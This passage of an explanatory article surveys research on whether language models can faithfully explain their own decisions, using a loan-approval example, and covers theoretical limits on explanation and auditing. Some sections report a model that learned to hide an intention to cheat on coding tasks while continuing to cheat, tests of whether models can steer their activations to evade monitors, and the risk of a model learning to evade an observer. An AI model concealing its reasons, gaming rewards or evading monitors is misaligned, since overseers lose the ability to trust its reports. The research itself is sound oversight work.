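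5. Use enough pairs of applications. An observer who goes from 80 to 86 correct out of 100 may have corrected ten predictions and spoiled four. If the letters made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 18% of the time.
6. Compare the observer's accuracy with at least three baselines: the same observer without the letter, with a letter by another model that reached the same decision, and with a letter that only restates the decision. Use several observers and report each one's results separately.
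7. Rerun some applications unchanged, and others with only the punctuation altered. If the decision often changes anyway, no letter could have predicted it, and the applicant should know that too.

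## Training a language model to explain itself

The tests in the lender's checklist can also supply training data. Rerunning the model on an edited application shows whether the edit changed the decision. Developers can then train the model to give the correct answer, but they seldom do. According to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), standard training rewards accurate statements about the outside world but not about the model itself. A model that credits A's guarantor in its letters may therefore never have been corrected.

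### Where the right answers come from

The developer has to decide what the model should learn to output, and how to find out which output is correct.

| Training target | Example | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from interpretability tools | "What does this internal signal respond to?" | A program that records which texts activate the signal |
| Outcomes of edits | "Would you still approve A with high debt?" | Running the model on the edited form |
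| Reward for passing a faithfulness test | "Why did you approve A?" | Running the model on an edited form and checking whether the letter mentions the edited fact |

Interpretability tools can provide labels that describe what happens inside the network, but these labels can be wrong. Anyone who can run the model can check the outcome of an edit, but labels based on these outcomes cover only the edits that somebody thought of. Training with a reward improves the letter itself, but the developer must keep recomputing the reward because both the decisions and the letters change as the model learns.

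### Learning from interpretability tools

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on three kinds of question.

- Feature descriptions: researchers can split a network's activations (the numbers its units pass on) into many directions, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text, such as city names. The model receives a direction and describes what activates it. The correct descriptions came from Neuronpedia, an online collection.
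- Activation patching: a program copies activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of". The model predicts whether the output changes, and to what.
- Input ablation: the program adds a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question. The model predicts whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what.

Training alters a model, so Li and colleagues kept the model they were explaining fixed and trained a copy of it. They also trained a different model on the same data. The scores below are out of 100. A language model graded the feature descriptions, and the other two rows count only predictions that were entirely correct.

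| Question | Model explained | Trained copy | Different model, trained | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Training mattered far more than the choice of model. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for about half the answers to change. The trained copy, Llama, also needed less data than the outside model, Qwen. With 0.8% of the feature descriptions, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

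Input ablation is the useful task for the lender, because applicants can act on facts in their application but not on directions in a network.

### Rewarding the letter itself

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and found that a model can learn to predict the effect of an edit and still leave that effect out of its explanations. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model judges that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" makes the model judge that Jordan wants to take credit instead, a faithful explanation has to mention the secrecy.

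Models were first trained to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed the decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66. But when the same models explained a decision, they still often failed to mention the insertions that had changed it.

Reinforcement learning worked better. In this method, a program scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned the insertion exactly when the insertion had changed the decision, and 0 otherwise. Cheah and colleagues judged the finished model by the correlation between mention and influence, a measure that is harder to cheat. If 90 of 100 insertions have no effect, a model that never mentions any of them gets 90% of the reward, even though its explanations don't show which insertions mattered. For Llama3.1-8B and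 Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset the models had not been trained on.

Training the models to disclose one kind of influence hardly helped them disclose another. After training on randomly inserted words, Llama became slightly better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but Qwen did not. Training on opinions did not help either model with random words. A lender that trains its model to disclose the influence of stray phrases therefore can't assume it will also disclose that of an applicant's politics.

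The reward also has the weakness of every test that changes one thing at a time. It would penalise a letter that mentioned A's low debt or stable job, so the model would learn to credit only A's income. The model could also earn the reward by changing either its explanation or its decision to make the two match, so the lender should check after training that the model still approves the same people.

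### Explanations that keep up with the model

A fixed set of correct answers goes out of date, because training a model to explain its behaviour also changes that behaviour. Suppose a model originally picks A with a hint and B without it, so the correct answer is that removing the hint would change its choice from A to B. If the model later picks B either way, that answer is wrong, but the model would probably still repeat it.

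Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that it often does not. They trained Qwen3-8B by minimizing

explanation error + λ · (drift from the original model's answers)

The first term uses labels that describe the original model, and the second keeps the model's ordinary answers close to what they were. The answers still drifted somewhat, so on some questions the old label no longer described the trained model. In those cases, its explanations matched its current behaviour instead of the old label 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements that depended on whether the user told the story in the first person, and 63% for refusals. When the researchers removed the second term, the model drifted further and its explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

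Guo and colleagues think the labels have to stay close enough to the model's current behaviour. When they replaced some labels with random wrong answers, the effect appeared if at least 70% of the labels were correct, but at 60% the explanations collapsed. However, the effect also appeared when all the labels described a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose correct labels matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples. The accuracy of Qwen's self-explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but they still fitted Qwen better than Llama. So 70% is not a general threshold, and they also report a learning-rate experiment that counts against their hypothesis.

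The researchers looked for a cause inside the network by copying activations between runs. This changed the answer and the explanation together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second term. This suggests that the explanation partly reuses the computation that produces the answer. Such reuse would also explain why a model taught to answer nonsense questions, without seeing any explanations of those answers, correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from the questions 90.5% of the time.

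If this holds more widely, a lender that retrains its model every month would not have to collect new labels each time. But Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single narrow task, and for each task they knew in advance which part of the prompt might matter.

### From planted hints to ordinary behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues look for causes of real decisions that nobody planted, using a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It found the arithmetic mistake that disappeared when the inputs "max" and "min" were renamed. CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. A second model, usually a stronger one, flags surprising behaviour and edits the prompt until it isolates a cause. Cheaper models can do this job at less than a tenth of the cost.

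The team used these investigations to train models in two ways. In edit prediction, the model receives one of its own responses and a proposed edit, and predicts whether the edit would change the behaviour. In open-ended explanation, the model writes a full report that names the causes and proposes experiments to confirm them.

Edit prediction improved in every setting for both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, including on questions with planted hints, which were not part of the training. The team believes this is the first time that training a model to explain the causes of its behaviour has carried over to a truly different task. The large model had investigated itself, so it was not simply copying a stronger model. Still, both models only roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same transcripts. A developer who already has an edit in mind can also run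 it instead of asking for a prediction.

Open-ended explanations would be more valuable because they could name a cause that nobody had thought to test. They improved notably in only one case, when the large model explained its answers to questions with hints. Its score for citing the hint when the hint had mattered rose from 0.59, near chance, to 0.68. The team also gave the new explanations to observers who had to predict the effects of edits. Weaker observers did better with them, but stronger ones did worse than when they read only the transcript. A lender can't yet expect this training to produce reliable explanations of why applicants were declined.

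### Does the model know something that outsiders can't learn?

Self-explanation would have an advantage if a model had privileged access to its own workings. Without such access, a lender could train a separate model to explain its lending model's decisions equally well. Mayne's team found that models' own explanations help observers slightly more than explanations from other models, but the models they studied had no special training. The standard test for privileged access trains two models on the same data about one of them, then compares how well each predicts that model's behavior.

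Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) introduced this test in *Looking Inward*. A typical question gives the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asks for the second letter of the answer the model would give. After training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was trained on the same facts and was generally the more capable model. The researchers suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then read off the letter. Their models failed when the behaviour was a long output, such as a story.

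A 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and others comes closer to the lender's problem. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe it as the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. The researchers trained GPT-4o to choose between flats, holidays and other options for 100 invented people, each with random weights for five attributes. The training data included the choices but not the weights. When asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute, the model gave figures that correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Training it on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for choices outside that training. Untrained models' guesses were unrelated to the weights, so common sense cannot explain the result. But the model may have stored the weights as facts about itself without observing its own decisions.

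*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, the newest positive result, gives Qwen3.6-27B an additional role as an observer that answers questions about what the model did or will do. In part of the training, the model receives a secret instruction to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer has to describe that trait from the response. The paper then tests whether the observer can detect flattery, lies and attempts to cheat on coding tasks. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random innocent one. The observer scores 0.907, while two larger outside models trained on the same data score 0.684 and 0.647.

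That gap overstates the value of access. A more capable outside model scored 0.828 by reading only the transcripts, without this training, which is 0.08 below the observer. The two low scores must therefore partly reflect something other than a lack of access, such as a poor fit between the training and those models. One of the tests also had only 40 cases.

Other experiments found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Karvonen's team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on CHIVE data about Qwen, and Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The two models also did equally well at predicting Llama's behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with Li's experiment on hints, in which Qwen led the same Llama model by 25 points.

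The length of the behaviour may explain the difference. An answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, which a model can compute internally before it reports. CHIVE studies behaviour that appears in some share of 30 full responses, which a model can't work through internally. This explanation would fit Binder's failure with long outputs. But Karvonen's team points out that Binder and colleagues found no advantage on hints either, and the team does not know why its result differs from Li's.

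Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. They compare introspection under a weaker definition to a patient waking up, reading a thermometer the doctor has used and announcing a fever. They asked four models to write a sentence and judge whether their temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

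### Is the advantage only a matter of format?

Singh and colleagues argue that some of the positive results follow from architecture. A model can read its own activations because it already works in that format, whereas an outside model first has to learn to translate them. This advantage comes from the matching format and does not require any special ability to introspect.

Li's own data support this for feature descriptions. The closely related Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as the trained copy did. On complete activations, the trained copy scored 49.7, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6. The larger model's score rose to 33.8 after the researchers trained a component to convert the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format.

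The argument doesn't explain the results for hints or Binder's experiments, where both models received only text. It also matters less to the lender than to a philosopher, because a model's reports about itself are still more accurate even if the reason is that it needs no translation. But the argument does count against treating the reports as evidence that the model monitors its own thinking.

Researchers have tried to show such monitoring directly through concept injection. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a direction that represents a concept to the activations of Claude models, then asked the models whether they detected an injected "thought". They sometimes did, and rarely reported one when nothing had been injected. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on open-weight models and added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model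 was obsessed with something, such as sushi. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. The models still could not tell the two cases apart when they were allowed to name the prompt as the source, so they seem to detect that something is odd but not to identify its source. With one wording of the instructions, Llama attributed 40% of real injections to injection and 38% to the prompt.

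*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control their activations, an ability that could let them evade monitoring tools. Four models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn they received a score computed from their activations, and they were told to raise it but not how it worked. The activations drifted similarly when the scores were random numbers. A few effects were statistically significant but small and inconsistent. For now, this is reassuring for anyone who monitors activations, though the largest model had 70 billion weights and none had been trained for the task.

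### Reports that bypass the state they describe

A report can be accurate without depending on the thing it describes. Suppose the lender's model forms an internal estimate of A's income from bank statements, and a developer trains it to report that estimate. The model could learn to reread the statements and calculate a second figure instead. The two figures would agree in ordinary tests, but if something corrupted the estimate used for the decision, the report would not reveal it.

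Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, use the term "causal bypass" for cases where a model's report about an internal value comes from somewhere other than that value. They test for it by overwriting the value while the model runs and checking whether the report follows the new value. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to report the activity of a single unit, and its reports were accurate on ordinary text. When they overwrote the value, reports about units in early layers could follow the new one, with correlations as high as 0.86. Reports about units in late layers were no better than chance unless the value belonged to the last word of the text.

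To fix this, they overwrite values at random during training and reward the model for reporting the new ones, alongside the usual examples. This removed most of the bypass. It also made reports of natural values more accurate, especially on text unlike the training data. The model did not learn to report units or layers left out of training, so the developer has to choose in advance which ones matter. This is feasible for a single unit in a small model, but nobody knows which units in a large model hold "the reason for declining B".

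The finding casts doubt on any training that checks only whether reports are correct. An agent trained by causal self-talk had to act on its reports, but an ordinary language model writes its letters after the decision, and they need not have anything in common with how it was made. Guo's patching experiment is encouraging because changes inside the network changed the answer and the explanation together, but it covered only questions with hints.

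### How training can teach a model to hide its reasons

The methods above reward explanations for matching behaviour. Penalising a model for what its explanations admit can make them match its behaviour less closely. In 2025, Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. The researchers therefore recommend against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

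The result differed from that of Cheah's experiment because the incentives were different. In Cheah's experiment, a model lost reward if it failed to mention something that had changed its decision. In OpenAI's experiment, the model could avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning the cheating in its text, and the second option did not require finding another way to solve the task.

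A lender could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its compliance staff mark down every draft letter that mentions the applicant's age, and the developer trains the model on those marks. The letters will stop mentioning age, whether or not the model stops using it. To discourage the use of age, the lender should test whether changing the age on the form changes the decision, and penalise the decision if it does.

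An observer role offers only partial protection, because it shares its weights with the model it reports on. Training the observer also raised the score of the model's answers to direct questions about its own conduct, from 0.776 to 0.892. This improvement shows that training one role affects the other. The researchers therefore advise against using the observer's reports to train the model, because the model might learn to evade the observer.

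## What no explanation method can achieve

Better training and testing can make explanations more faithful, but some demands are mathematically impossible to meet. A lender that promises its regulator that it will meet one of these demands will fail, whatever method it uses.

### A short account of the whole model

Ten yes-or-no features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applicants. A rule can approve or refuse each of them independently, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, and specifying an arbitrary one takes a table of 1,024 bits, one per applicant. No description language can shorten most of these tables by much. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ texts of at most 1,013 bits, and each can describe only one rule, so fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than its table.

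The exceptions are rules with structure, such as "I and (D or J)", which takes 14 characters, or 112 bits at eight bits each, and gives the decision in all 1,024 cases. This count shows only that no method can find a short description for every model. It doesn't show that a lender's model lacks one, because a model that has learned from data is unlikely to be an arbitrary rule.

Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea exact. The complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f for every input. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f, and proves that g must be wrong somewhere if K(g) is smaller than K(f):

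1. Suppose g agrees with f on every input.
2. Then the shortest program for g also computes f.
3. So K(f) is at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

By definition, any explanation shorter than K(f) must be wrong for some input, because K(f) is the length of the shortest complete description of f. This gives little practical guidance. The error may affect one applicant in a million. K(f) also doesn't depend on the size of the model in use, so a network with a million weights that computes the loan rule still has a perfect one-line explanation. No program can compute K in general, so a lender may never know whether its model has a shorter description than the ones it has found.

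The quantitative bounds also show how wrong a short explanation must be. If a rule on ten features is chosen at random, any given explanation matches it for about half the applicants, and the chance that it matches for at least three-quarters is below 2⁻¹⁸⁴. There are fewer than 2¹⁷⁴ explanations of at most 173 bits, so for all but about one rule in a thousand, every explanation that short is wrong for more than a quarter of the applicants.

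Rao states this result for explanations almost as long as the full table, but that claim is too strong. About 600 bits can list the decisions for 600 of the 1,024 applicants, and one more bit can give the more common decision among the other 424. That explanation is wrong for at most 212 applicants, or 21%.

For models that output a score, Rao divides the input space into a grid and lists one score per cell. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, the scores of two inputs never differ by more than the distance between the inputs, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. Then 64 cells are enough for any such model with two features, and about 1.1 trillion are enough for any with ten. Many models need far fewer. Rao also states that short explanations of every such model have at least a certain error, but this is false for a model with a constant score, which one number describes exactly.

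### Performance, brevity and complete faithfulness

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. They prove that, for any input x and output y,

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log₂(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

- Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI outputs y when given x. If y is the right answer, −log₂ Q(y|x) is 0 for an AI that always gives it and large for one that rarely does. Its average over real cases measures performance, and lower is better.
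- e is a completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on x, |e| is its length in characters, and L is the largest number of bits a character can take. The logarithm after it pays for marking where the explanation ends.
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. Its average over real cases measures how complex the environment is.
- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

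The proof uses the explanation to compress the answer. Anyone who has the explanation e can work out the probability of every output, and can therefore use a standard code that gives likely outputs short codewords. In this code, y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the codeword are enough to reconstruct y, so together they cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that produces it. If the environment is complex and the AI performs well, a completely faithful explanation must therefore be long, which means the four conditions cannot all hold.

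The theorem applies to any AI that is a program, whether or not it uses random numbers. But its standard for an explanation is strict. A fixed program must be able to use the explanation to compute the probability of every possible output, to any precision. A model's code and weights meet this standard, but they are too long for a person to read in practice. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night could read about 4 billion bits a year, so a model with a billion 16-bit weights would take about four years.

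Suppose a model has memorised a million random ten-digit phone numbers. Each number contains about 33 bits that no short program can compute from the subscriber's name. For a question about one number, the inequality requires an explanation of about 33 bits, which is just the number itself. It never requires much more than the length of the answer, because a program can always print the answer. The theorem as stated therefore does not show that explanations of a chatbot's 200-word reply must be unreadable, since it would allow a complete explanation of about 200 words. But the same coding argument, applied to all million names at once, shows that one explanation of the whole model needs about 33 million bits.

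Unpredictable complexity in the output does not lengthen the explanation. If the right output is a record of 1,000 fair coin flips, the best possible model gives each flip even odds, and one sentence explains that model completely. Long explanations become unavoidable when a model encodes many separate facts. Nobody can compute C(y|x) in general, so whether a particular task requires a long explanation is usually a matter of judgement.

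### Why an explanation of one decision escapes

These results do not affect the explanation {income, low debt}. The lender's output is a single yes or no, so C(y|x) is at most a small constant and the inequality imposes almost no constraint. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, even "approved, with certainty" would be a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on A's application, although it gives no reason.

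The explanation {income, low debt} gives a reason that guarantees approval for four of the 16 possible applicants. It can be short because it doesn't cover the other 12. Suzuki and Wang's theorem shows that short explanations of complex models will remain incomplete, but an incomplete explanation can still be entirely true. Their conclusion that AI governance should assume that explanations will remain unfaithful therefore goes too far.

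A reader still learns little about the rest of the model. If the reader knows only that A was approved, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 rules on four features remain possible. The guarantee for {income, low debt} settles three more cases and reduces that number to 2¹² = 4,096.

Many popular explanations rule out fewer possibilities. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if the models still possible after it are, as a group, less able to fit random labels than the models possible before it. By this test, SHAP scores and anchors are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, but informative if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow. A gradient, for example, gives the slope of the model's curve at the applicant's own income, but the curve can bend immediately after that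 point, so the slope does not constrain it anywhere else.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose a general property of the model, such as how abruptly its output can change, or give explanations that hold for a whole region of inputs. They doubt that current local methods could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. But that article concerns the main elements of one decision, which an applicant can understand without being able to reconstruct the model. The doubt is more serious for an auditor, who wants to know how the model treats everyone else.

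### Can a system understand itself?

A system can contain a full description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that for any task a program can perform on the text of other programs, some program performs that task on its own text. Such a program stores a quotation of one part of itself, along with instructions for rebuilding the rest. To print its full text, it uses the quotation twice, once as instructions and once inside quotation marks.

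In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source code. They find no evidence that current language models have such complete access to themselves, but this limit comes from how engineers build the models, not from logic.

By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide from a program's full text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Suppose a procedure could decide whether any given program approves applicant A. Take any program P and write a new one that first runs P and then approves A. The new program approves A exactly when P finishes, so the procedure would also decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

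Rice's theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary neural network, because the network always finishes after a fixed number of steps and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. Someone could in principle run the network on every input, but a language model that reads 1,000 word pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, and finding a counterexample without trying them all is still NP-hard. Rice's theorem also allows proofs about particular programs, such as those a solver provides. The theorem does apply to an AI agent that can write and run its own programs with no limit on time or memory.

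Some writers make the stronger claim that complete understanding is impossible. Prost (2020) argues in *The Epistemic Landscape* that every explanation is a finite text, so we could number them all. For every set of these numbers, there is a question about how some explanation relates to that set. There are more sets than numbers, so Prost concludes that some phenomena have no explanation. The counting is right, but no finite text can name most of those sets, so nobody could ask most of the questions. The argument also has no consequence for a single finite system such as the loan rule, whose behaviour on all 16 applicants fits in a table.

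*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) argues that a system able to refer to itself cannot answer the question of its own limits. Taken literally, this is false, because ordinary arithmetic proves a theorem about its own limits, namely that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

According to *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026), David Wolpert showed a narrower result, that any finite device that makes predictions can end up in a situation that contradicts its own prediction. If the lender's model must forecast its decision on A, and the software then does the opposite, no forecast can be right. But an outsider's forecast would also fail if the software reversed it, and either forecast could be right if it were hidden from the software. The obstacle is that the forecast affects the decision, so the result gives no reason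 to doubt that a model could correctly report why it approved A.

### Catching false explanations from outside

Applicants who distrust a lender could pool their letters and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many letters this takes. In the paper's setting, an explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model inside it. For {income, low debt}, the region is everyone with both advantages and the rule is "approve". The auditor receives the decisions and explanations for a random sample of applicants and must estimate how many of the explanations are wrong too often within their regions.

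Only another applicant in the same region can contradict an explanation, so small regions are hard to audit. If the smallest region contains a share λ of all applicants, the number of letters needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With too few letters, every auditing method has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds with a number of letters proportional to 1/λ times a factor that depends on the required accuracy.

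Their lower bound assumes at least one continuous feature, such as exact income, so it doesn't cover the yes-or-no loan form. On that form, {income, low debt} applies to a quarter of possible applicants, and contradictions would soon appear. But if an explanation gives ranges for 20 independent features, and half of all applicants fall within each range, only about one applicant in a million meets all 20 conditions.

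The regions can be far smaller still. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. At a point on the outer sphere, an explanation that uses a straight boundary either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data, where d is the number of features. With 30 features, that is less than one point in 68 trillion.

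They conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations in this way. This conclusion is too strong for short forms of explanation, and they themselves accept that anchors can be auditable when there are few features. Their framework also leaves out SHAP scores, which don't specify a region. But passing the audit would not prove a lender honest, because a lender can still pick correct explanations that leave out age.

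The size of the region matters much less if the auditor can choose the inputs. If an explanation is wrong for 1% of its region, running the model on 300 random inputs from that region will reveal the error with 95% probability, however small the region is.
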